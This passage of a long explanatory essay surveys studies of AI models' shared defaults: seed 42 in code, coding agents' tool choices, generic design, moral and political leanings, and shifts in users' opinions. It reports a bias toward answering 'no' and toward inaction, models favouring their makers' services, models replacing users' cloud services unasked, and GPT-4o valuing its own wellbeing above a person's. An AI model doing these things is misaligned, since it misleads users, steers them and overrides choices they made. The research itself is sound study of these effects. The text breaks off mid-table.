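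People can only avoid habits they know about. "Delve" became a joke, but "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and have stayed more common in podcasts than expected. In the synonym game, 97% of participants didn't notice that the chatbot was choosing its words. Habits of plot or argument are even harder to spot.

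## Choices left to the model in code, tools and design

People who have a model write a program may never read most of it, and many of the choices in it seem too small to check. One is the random seed, the starting value for the fixed calculation that a computer uses to produce "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so programmers set one to let other people repeat their results exactly. If a program shuffles its data, seeds 7 and 42 give different orders, and there is normally no reason to expect either to work better.

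Many programmers use 42 as a random seed, after the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 Python programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Of the 25,300 programs that set a seed, 62% used 42 at least once. That share rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026.

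The convention was already spreading before ChatGPT. To separate the earlier trend from any change in it, Burtch fitted the same kind of equation that Sourati and colleagues used for the variety of published texts. The share grew by 0.315 percentage points a month before the release, and this monthly growth then rose by 0.918 points, to about 1.23 points. Burtch's text gives 0.92 points as the monthly increase after the release, but that is only the change in the trend. The higher rate also fits the data better, since it would bring the share to about 94% by May 2026, close to the actual figure, while 0.92 points a month would bring it to only 81%. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have been roughly 55%.

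Machine-learning code on GitHub shows the same pattern. In early 2026, more than 70% of the files that set a random seed used 42.

To link the increase to AI more directly, Burtch trained a classifier to recognise the comments that models write in code. After adjusting for differences between contests, the same contestant's programs were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 when their comments looked entirely AI-written than when they looked entirely human-written. This suggests that AI contributed, but the difference is far too small to account for a rise of nearly 50 points. The classifier probably misses a lot of AI use, because contestants can delete the comments. Some people may also have copied 42 from other contestants' published programs.

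### Similar wording, different methods

A shared seed is weak evidence that programmers solve problems in the same way, so Burtch compared whole programs using two kinds of vector. The first, TF-IDF, represents the words and symbols in a program and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain. The second comes from Voyage code-3, a model trained to find code that does a similar job, even when it is written differently.

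Burtch checked that the vectors measure different things with 25 artificial programs, which combined five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. These were the average distances between them:

| Pair of programs | TF-IDF (wording) | Voyage (approach) |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The two measures separate surface form from content well here, though real programs differ in many more ways at once.

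For the main test, Burtch took each contestant's last program before the deadline, removed the comments, and replaced every seed with the same placeholder so the spread of 42 could not affect the result. The average TF-IDF distance between programs in the same contest was steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT's release, then fell by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 by May 2026. For the Voyage distance, the change in trend was −0.0007 a month, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

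A second measure, the effective rank, counts the independent directions in which a contest's programs differ:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction k. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. The TF-IDF rank was about 33 at ChatGPT's release, and its monthly trend then dropped by 0.16. The Voyage rank had no such drop.

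Burtch concludes that the wording of the programs has converged but finds no evidence that the approaches have. The Voyage distance doesn't rule out that approaches converged as fast as wording, because the 95% confidence interval for its monthly change runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006. The effective rank is stronger evidence against this, because its interval, from −0.019 to 0.106, excludes a drop anywhere near 0.16. But for every extra ten percentage points of AI-labelled programs in a contest, the TF-IDF distance was 0.017 smaller and the Voyage distance 0.009 smaller. The safest reading is that wording converged more than approaches, which may have converged a little.

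Among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, programs also became more similar to competitors' programs in wording, but not measurably in approach. Newcomers who depend on AI therefore don't explain the change in wording.

Burtch also found that variable names, library names, and the functions that load data or draw charts became more alike in the code, while the calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this to people specifying some choices and delegating the rest. A contestant may ask for a particular kind of model but is unlikely to say what to call the variables, so the assistant uses its default names. The same division of labour could explain why AI editing makes prose style more uniform while mostly preserving the writer's meaning.

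This explanation fits the pattern, but Burtch could not see what contestants had asked their assistants to do. Kaggle is also an unusual setting, because a contestant who uses the same method as everyone else is unlikely to win. An office programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care how the assistant fixes it. People may also let the model choose the method when they think it will choose better than they would. In both cases, Burtch expects methods to converge more.

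Similar approaches could cause problems that similar variable names don't. Kaggle scores programs on one set of test data during a contest and on another at the end, and a method that suits the first set too closely does worse on the second. Across 129 contests, scores fell more from the first set to the second when the published programs were more alike. But similarity varied mostly between contests with different tasks, rather than between earlier and later years, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

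### Which tools a coding agent installs

The convergence in library names affects both software and wording. A library is ready-made code that a program relies on, and replacing one later can take a lot of work. Programmers increasingly leave the choice of library to a coding agent, which lets a model read a project, edit its files and run commands. An agent asked to add a database can install one as well as suggest one.

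In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested three models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They sent 2,430 requests across four small projects, resetting the project after each one. The requests, such as "add user authentication", never named a product. Ong and Vikati could identify the main tool chosen in 2,073 cases. The publisher, Amplifying (2026), sells software companies measurements of how often agents choose their products, so it benefits if people think these choices matter.

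Amplifying later ran the same requests on a newer model, as it reports in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The table compares the most common choice for six tasks:

| Task | Three earlier Claude models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and releasing code automatically | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Taking payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Buttons, menus and other page components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
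| Keeping track of data within a web page | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Storing results for quick reuse (caching) | Redis, 42% | The agent's own code, 57% |
| Switching features on and off | The agent's own code, 69% | The agent's own code, 71% |

Some of these percentages are based on few cases. Stripe's 100%, for example, is 21 choices out of 21. But the differences between the columns show that a default can change considerably with a new model. The largest general change was towards code that the agent writes itself, which rose from 12% of choices in the first survey to 21.4% with Fable 5.

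These surveys don't show that the choices are quirks, because nobody gave the same requests to human developers. Perhaps most of them would also choose Stripe. There is stronger evidence of a quirk when a model avoids a widely used tool. In the first survey, the models never made Redux, a popular alternative to Zustand, their main choice in the 88 relevant answers, although they mentioned it 23 times. But they may have been right to prefer something newer.

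The choices also depended on the project. To put a website online, Claude always chose Vercel in the JavaScript projects but mostly chose Railway in the Python one. A user's existing project can therefore affect the choice even if the user doesn't describe it. Rewording a request mattered less, and the choice stayed the same across wordings 76% of the time on average.

### Differences between agents

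Using agents from different companies would reduce the concentration if they chose different tools. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had the same most common choice in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those, both most often wrote the code themselves, and in the seventh both most often chose Grafana, a tool for viewing a program's records.

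Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a larger comparison by Armature, a company that sells "growth services" to makers of developer tools and says it studies how to get agents to pick products. Armature ran Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on 75 projects, with a language model playing the user. All three agents picked the same vendor for the same task in 42% of cases. For a voice assistant, Claude Code picked Twilio, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API, and Cursor picked Vapi.

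Pinggy takes the 42% to mean that the agents rarely agree, but a match between three agents is a demanding test. Suppose that each agent chooses independently and picks a leading vendor 75% of the time and two others 12.5% of the time each. The chance that all three match is:

0.75³ + 0.125³ + 0.125³ ≈ 0.43

An agreement rate of 42% can therefore occur when one vendor wins about three quarters of the work. Averages also hide large differences between categories. Stripe won about nine out of ten payment tasks across the three agents, so a developer who switched agents would probably still get Stripe.

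Armature's commercial interest is one reason to treat its figures with some caution. Another is that it published results for only 5,292 of the 16,893 sessions it ran, and Pinggy doesn't explain how those 5,292 were chosen.

The differences may come partly from how often the agents search the web. Codex searched in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%. An agent that relies on memory is more likely to choose whatever was popular when developers collected its training data. But searching doesn't make a choice neutral, because the agent then depends on what it finds. Agents often chose the email service Postmark over its rival Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day.

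### What reaches real projects

The surveys used new or simulated projects, where an agent has unusual freedom. Twist and Zhang (2026) studied real projects in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that the project's owners can accept or reject. Across 26,760 pull requests, five coding agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, and only 1.3% of the requests added a new library to the project's list of required libraries.

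Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with models' narrow preferences in isolated coding tasks, and suggest that a project's context and the agent's greater autonomy encourage broader choices. A simpler explanation is that people had already chosen most of the libraries. An agent editing a project built on React will use React, whatever it would have chosen itself. The total of 3,988 therefore mostly reflects how varied the 1,832 projects were, and there is no comparable figure for people.

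The study shows that a model's default tools have limited influence on established projects. They should matter most when someone starts a new project, and Twist and Zhang found that much of the variety in newly added libraries came from a few requests that created whole projects. Their sample included only projects that at least 100 people had bookmarked on GitHub, so it left out most small or new projects, where agents probably make more of the choices.

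Coding agents have also become more common since Twist and Zhang's data ended in November 2025. Amplifying (2026) checked 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub in December 2026 and found that 17.8% had visible signs of a coding agent, nearly always Claude Code. In a separate sample of 268 accepted requests from agents in larger projects, a person had reviewed 44%. In the rest, an agent's choice of library could have been accepted without anyone checking it.

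### Models that favour their own company's services

OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for testing new features, and Anthropic owns Bun, a program for running JavaScript. In Amplifying's comparison, Codex chose Statsig for 27% of the relevant requests and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun 63% of the time and Codex 13%, though these figures are based on only 30 answers per agent. Favouritism may not explain these gaps, because the agents differed just as much on some products that neither company owns. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers for 49% of the relevant requests, compared with 9% for Claude Code. Amplifying notes that differences in training data could produce the same pattern.

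Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested for favouritism more carefully. They designed 20 programming tasks that need an outside service, such as storing files or turning speech into text, and that several companies' services can perform. Ten of the models they tested came from companies with a service to promote: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as a comparison. For each task, the bias is:

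bias = share of a model's programs that use its own company's service − share of the comparison models' programs that use the same service

If a Google model uses Google's service in 60% of its programs and the comparison models do so in 40%, the bias is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the second share matters because any model might choose a popular or well-documented service. Six of the ten models had a clear bias towards their own company when they answered single requests. The bias was larger when models worked as agents and wrote ten files for one project. These were the three largest results, in percentage points:

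| Model | Single requests | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

The researchers counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because the two companies are partners. GPT-5.4 Mini was still biased in single requests when they counted only OpenAI's services. Listing the alternatives in the request did not reliably reduce the bias.

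A first choice also affected later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in a project's first file, it used Google in 90.3% of the later files the researchers checked, even though those files did unrelated jobs. Staying with one provider can make sense, since the project then needs only one account and one bill. But in the same tasks, and after the same first choice, four of the five company models that the researchers could compare stayed with their own company 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the comparison models stayed with that company. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly differed.

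The study shows that the models' writing is biased, but not why. A company might train its model on more of its own documentation without meaning to promote anything, or it might want its model to recommend its services. Only in the first case would the bias be a quirk, and outsiders can't tell which case applies. Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly avoided Google's services in single requests, which would be odd if Google had trained its models to advertise them. The comparison models may also have their own biases, and the study did not test Anthropic's models.

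Catal and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of model preferences. Lukas Twist and others found that models consistently favour certain libraries and programming languages. Fei Gu and others argue that models choose widely used libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. Xiaoyu Zhang and others found that models sometimes replaced a cloud service in existing code without being asked. In those cases the model was overriding a choice the user had already made, not just filling in a default.

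### Arbitrary and sound defaults

A default is sound if it is better for the user than the alternatives, and arbitrary if another choice would have worked equally well, as with the random seed 42. Stripe may be a sound default for payments, but Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether Claude chooses a tool for its quality or because the tool is common in its training data.

A model's default can also be a sound choice if the model writes better code with it than with the alternatives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, had six models write code with 170 Python libraries and scored the results for correctness, speed, readability and other qualities. About 11% of the pairs of competing libraries had significantly different scores. In one example, GPT-4o's code for converting a map file from one coordinate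 system to another scored 90.28 with the GDAL library and 48.83 with Shapely.

That example is not entirely fair, because GDAL can read and convert map files, while Shapely mainly handles geometric shapes and needs other libraries to do either. The general point is still reasonable. Someone who depends on a model to write and repair the code may do better with a library the model uses well, even if an experienced programmer would prefer another.

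A preference like this can reinforce itself. If models write better code with a popular library, more people use it and publish examples, and the next models learn from those examples. Models could then pass over a better-designed new library because they were trained on too few examples of it. The study warns of this "Matthew effect" but doesn't measure whether it is happening. Models can still favor a newer library, though. In JavaScript projects, Fable 5 chose Drizzle, a fairly new database library, 13 times and the better-established Prisma once.

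Defaults that are sound for each user can still be risky when everyone shares them, as the theory of monoculture predicts. If most new shops take payments through Stripe, they all lose sales when Stripe has an outage, however reliable it normally is. Having an agent write its own code avoids that dependence but makes widespread mistakes harder to fix. One update can often fix a mistake in a shared library for every project that installs it, but if a model writes the same mistake into thousands of separate programs, each owner has to find and correct it.

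An arbitrary default may be harmless or even useful when many people share it. For example, programmers can read each other's work more easily if they all use the same variable names. How much a default matters therefore depends more on what happens if it is wrong than on how common it is.

### Fonts and purple gradients

People who ask a model for a web page usually say what the page is for and leave the look to the model. In Anthropic's guide *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, Rajasekaran (2025) acknowledges that Claude's designs tend to be generic and conservative unless users ask for something else. Anthropic also offers *Frontend Design*, an add-on with instructions for making pages more distinctive. In a copy of those instructions, Anthropic tells Claude never to use "overused font families" such as Inter, Roboto and Arial, or clichés such as purple gradients on white backgrounds.

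These documents are good evidence that Anthropic noticed a habit, but they don't show how common it was. People also use Arial and Roboto often, so the fonts alone wouldn't identify a page as AI-made. The purple gradient is more distinctive, since very few subjects call for one.

The instructions also suggest displacement, in which suppressing one favourite can produce another. A version of the text that levix reproduced in *通过 Claude Skills 提升前端设计质量* includes a warning that Claude still tends to settle on common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk. The instructions for Claude Design, a later Anthropic product, added Fraunces to the list of overused fonts, according to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. By August 2026, the add-on's list of giveaways included cream-and-terracotta colour schemes, as described in Claude Marketplaces' *Frontend Design*. Nobody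 has published counts of these features over time, so some of the new favourites may have been there all along and become noticeable only when purple became less common.

### Pictures that drift towards a lighthouse

An experiment with images shows what a model produces as it gradually loses the user's instructions. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a written prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the prompt for the next picture. The researchers ran the loop 700 times from varied prompts, for 100 rounds each, at seven settings of randomness.

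Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports on a test with four image models and four describing models. The pictures ended up in just 12 groups of similar images, including palatial interiors and, once again, lighthouses, now in storms. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music". The pictures still converged with more randomness, longer starting prompts or different models.

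Burtch's distinction between specified and delegated choices can help explain this. A caption can't include everything in a picture, so the image model has to fill in the rest. If an unusual detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, its chance of still being there is 35% after ten rounds and less than 1 in 30,000 after 100. A common feature can return after it disappears, because the image model often adds it without being asked. Eventually the models' defaults determine nearly the whole picture.

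Hintze blames the drift mainly on the training data, which reflects what people like to photograph. That would explain the palaces and dramatic coastlines, although the experiment didn't compare models trained on different pictures. People also lose unusual details when they pass a story or drawing along a chain, so some of the drift comes from repeated copying.

Few people use image models this way. A designer who asked for a market in Lagos and got a lighthouse would reject the picture long before the hundredth round. The loop therefore exaggerates how uniform people's pictures will become, but it reveals defaults that a detailed prompt would hide. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, even a picture that had stayed much the same for hundreds of rounds sometimes changed suddenly into another of the generic scenes.

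## Moral and political leanings

People ask chatbots whether to report a dishonest employer or how to respond when a son comes out as gay. The answer may reflect a leaning the developer chose, such as support for equal rights, or one that nobody chose. Only the second kind is a quirk, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

### A bias towards "no" and towards doing nothing

For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The dilemmas included whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices and whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more often than the human participants did, even when acting would have helped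 more people.

The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of a question's wording. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

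Suppose a model recommends helping a roommate in 40% of its answers when helping means answering "yes", and in 60% when it means answering "no". The gap of 20 percentage points comes from the wording of the question. Among people, the average gap was 4.6 points, according to 404 Media, while the four models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and when they used everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. People's answers stayed fairly stable.

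A preference for inaction may be reasonable, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a company may want a cautious chatbot. But the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so a rule against causing harm can't be the whole explanation. The bias towards "no" is a clearer quirk, because it can reverse a model's advice on the same dilemma when the question is reworded, which no moral outlook supports.

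The biases seem to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chatbot version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of chatbot answers are not enough to detect these biases. A rater who sees one sensible "no" cannot know that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

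This evidence about training comes from one family of models, and all four of the original models are now old.

### Trade-offs between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a broader claim, that large models have coherent systems of values. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², and fitted the choices with this formula:

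P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference into a probability, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above y's. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of cases.

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

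U(N) = a × ln N + b

GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Most of the models had similar preferences on 150 US policy proposals, and the researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

A rate of ten to one can reflect a weak preference. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is exp((b for Japan − b for the US)/a). A rate of ten to one then means that the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life as strongly as it prefers ten lives to one in the same country. Suppose a is 0.1, the two values of b differ by 0.23, and each variance is 1. The rate is then ten to one, but the model would choose the Japanese life only 56% of the time. It would choose to save ten people over one just as often, so its main fault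 would be that the number of lives barely affects its choices.

The result also depends on forcing the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. It valued the lives unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair.

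This suggests that the ranking matters mainly when a model has to choose. The unequal values may still be real. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright, and people who claim to be impartial can still discriminate.

Trivial changes in how a question is presented can affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of words, the responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against the effect of order by presenting each pair in both orders.

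### What changes with the task

More recent tests separate a model's stable values from its unstable ones. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five settings. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no other task.

The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude the ratio was 3.68. Some of this spread is noise, since the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if the task has no effect.

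A related test of preferences between countries suggests that noise is not the main cause. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, changing the wording in 10%, and changing the randomness of the answers in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce.

Some of the shifts concern safety. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings. A safety test that used only one setting could easily miss this.

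Models therefore have some stable, broad preferences, such as saving lives over receiving money, but most of these are sensible and presumably what their developers want. The exact rates at which models trade one outcome for another are probably unintended, but they vary too much with the task to count as fixed preferences. Of the leanings tested so far, the bias towards "no" best fits the definition of a quirk.

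### Whether Claude's constitution has a culture

Anthropic chooses some of its models' values openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tests whether such values belong to a particular part of the world.

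Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The selection favoured questions on which countries disagree most. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers from Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28.

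On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. These are four of them:

| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Range of country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Whether the death penalty is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Whether army takeovers belong in a democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87–8.58 |
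| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.01–1.64 |

Pourdavood's conclusion that Claude holds positions no human population holds is misleading, because it compares one respondent with national averages. A country can average 10 only if everybody answers 10, so any individual who answers 10 on homosexuality is also outside the range of national averages. The question about drug addicts allows only the answers 1 and 2, and both are outside the range. Claude's resemblance to northern Europe is much better supported than the claim that it is more extreme than any society.

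Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose relatives disapprove of a gay son. In some requests, the user first said which of 12 countries they were writing from. This barely affected the advice, with an average shift of 0.11 standard deviations and no change in three quarters of the comparisons. On gender and family, Claude gave a clear recommendation 80% of the time and never deferred to the user's own culture or values.

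However, one sentence about location is a weak hint. A user who describes what her family expects and what could happen if she refuses may get different advice.

The study can't answer the question in its title, because it has no comparison with a similar model trained without a constitution. English-language training data could produce the same leaning. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the results don't show the effects of the constitution published in January 2026. Whatever the cause, Anthropic presumably intended Claude to support gender equality, but it may not have intended a user in Bangladesh to get nearly the same family advice as one in Sweden.

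### Essays and reviews that change position

A model's leaning matters more if it changes what people argue. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) had 100 Americans each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write much of their text.

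The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without AI. For example, if three in ten essays were neutral without AI, about five in ten would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model. Someone with no firm opinion might both write a neutral essay and rely more on the model. The 68.9% may therefore partly reflect who became a heavy user, as well as the model's effect. Light users' essays resembled those of people without AI, which fits either explanation.

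A second test avoids this problem by giving models essays that people had already written. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 students' 2021 essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each, and asked three models to revise them. Some instructions allowed only grammar corrections.

The models still changed the meaning of some passages. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. When editing the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

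The paper gives examples of such reversals but doesn't count them. Its main measure is how far each essay's vector moved. The students' own revisions moved the vectors a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction. But the vectors reflect both style and meaning, so some of this movement may come from changes in style. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The expert feedback may also have prompted changes in substance, despite the instruction to correct only grammar.

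Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence from professional work in peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A detection program classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews of papers submitted for 2026 as AI-generated. The researchers compared human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 or so papers, so differences in the papers' quality can't explain the results.

Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviewers to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise a lack of it. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method would still work on a larger scale). The AI reviews also gave higher scores, by an average of 0.3 points (4.43 against 4.13) rather than the full point stated in the study's abstract.

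Human reviewers' priorities vary, but a fifth of the reviews now share a model's priorities. Researchers who want their papers accepted will probably adapt to those priorities. Reproducibility is a good criterion, though, and reviewers who have a model write their reviews may have had different priorities anyway.

### Suggestions that change opinions

The strongest evidence that a model can shift opinions comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. It comes from the group of Mor Naaman, who also worked on the study in which AI suggestions made Indian writing more American.

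Participants wrote short essays about social issues, such as standardized tests in schools or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Some wrote alone, while others saw a language model's suggestions as they typed. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, the researchers had secretly set up the model to favour one side. Afterwards, participants answered a survey about the issue.

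People who saw the biased suggestions moved about 0.5 points towards the model's position on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Even people who used none of the suggested text shifted, Scientific American reports. Similar suggestions shown as static text had less influence, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, so something about receiving them while writing must add to the effect.

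Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. The researchers tried warning people before they wrote and telling them about the bias afterwards, but neither significantly reduced the shift.

A survey taken right after the task can't show whether the new opinion lasts, which would require a second survey weeks later. Some participants may simply have wanted to agree with the essay they had just written.

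These suggestions were also biased on purpose, and ordinary assistants may be much less biased. A study in *PNAS Nexus* comes closer to normal use. Its senior author, the sociologist Daniel Karell, explains in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the framing of a chatbot's accurate answers about history can influence opinions, even if nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade. Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts.

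Even a modest effect can matter across a population, because shifts in the same direction don't cancel out. Spreading users over several companies' models may not reduce the effect much, since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were more alike.

### Why an accidental leaning is harder to contest

When a model's stance is deliberate, someone has chosen it and usually written it down. Because Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, critics can object to specific parts of it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, argues that the constitution's explicit limits and its structure create risks. *Living constitutions* (2026) criticises Anthropic's move from widely recognised sources towards its own ethical reasoning, and concludes that this makes the document illegitimate for Claude's users. Anthropic can answer such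 objections or revise the text, and users who disagree with it can choose another model.

No company has published a policy that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, so critics have no policy to quote and nobody has to defend one. Users see one reply at a time, and a single "no" looks reasonable. Critics have to run thousands of comparisons to show a pattern, and the developer can reply, often correctly, that the result depends on the wording. Even if both sides accept the result, they may not know what to change. Pourdavood, for example, could not separate the influence of the constitution from the influence of the training data.

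Developers could replace accidental preferences with chosen ones. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census data. This reduced the model's measured political bias, including in situations it was not trained on. Critics could object to the choice of assembly, since a sample of simulated Americans has no special authority over users in Kenya or Peru, but they would know what they were disputing.

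### Rules about influence, and the problem of neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules about how their models may influence users' opinions. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions instruct them to take an objective point of view by default and never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

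Such rules work better against open persuasion than against accidental leanings, because a model can favour answering "no" or frame history in a particular way without any agenda behind it.

A more basic objection is that no neutral default exists. A model that recommends doing nothing favours the status quo. Giving the same family advice everywhere treats one set of values as universal, but adapting it to local custom may fail the people whom the custom harms. In the tests by Trhlik and colleagues, even the prompt with no task produced a leaning, with all five models ranking countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the five settings.

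Calling for balance on a question is also taking a position, because it treats the question as open. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 judging answers to Urdu questions, such as whether a system would improve if women were removed from jobs. The model often marked down answers that firmly defended women's rights for leaving out conservative religious counterarguments. The researchers consider these questions settled, so they regard the model's demand for balance as the error.

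*Living constitutions* suggests building separate constitutions on existing laws and traditions, and uses Denmark as an example. That would make the values more familiar to Danish users, but it wouldn't settle disagreements among Danes.

Some leanings are more defensible than others, even though there is no neutral default. A developer can correct the bias towards "no" without deciding whether to help the roommate, because equivalent questions should get equivalent answers whatever one's values. Where the values are in dispute, Trhlik and colleagues recommend publishing any claim about a model's preferences together with the tasks that produced it. Users and critics could then check whether the leaning also appears in the tasks they care about.

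## Ways to make outputs more varied

Some of a model's uniformity is useful. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer, but people who ask for a riddle shouldn't all get the same riddle. Developers who want more varied output therefore have to decide which answers should differ and how.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight kinds, according to which differences a user would find meaningful:

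| Kind of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
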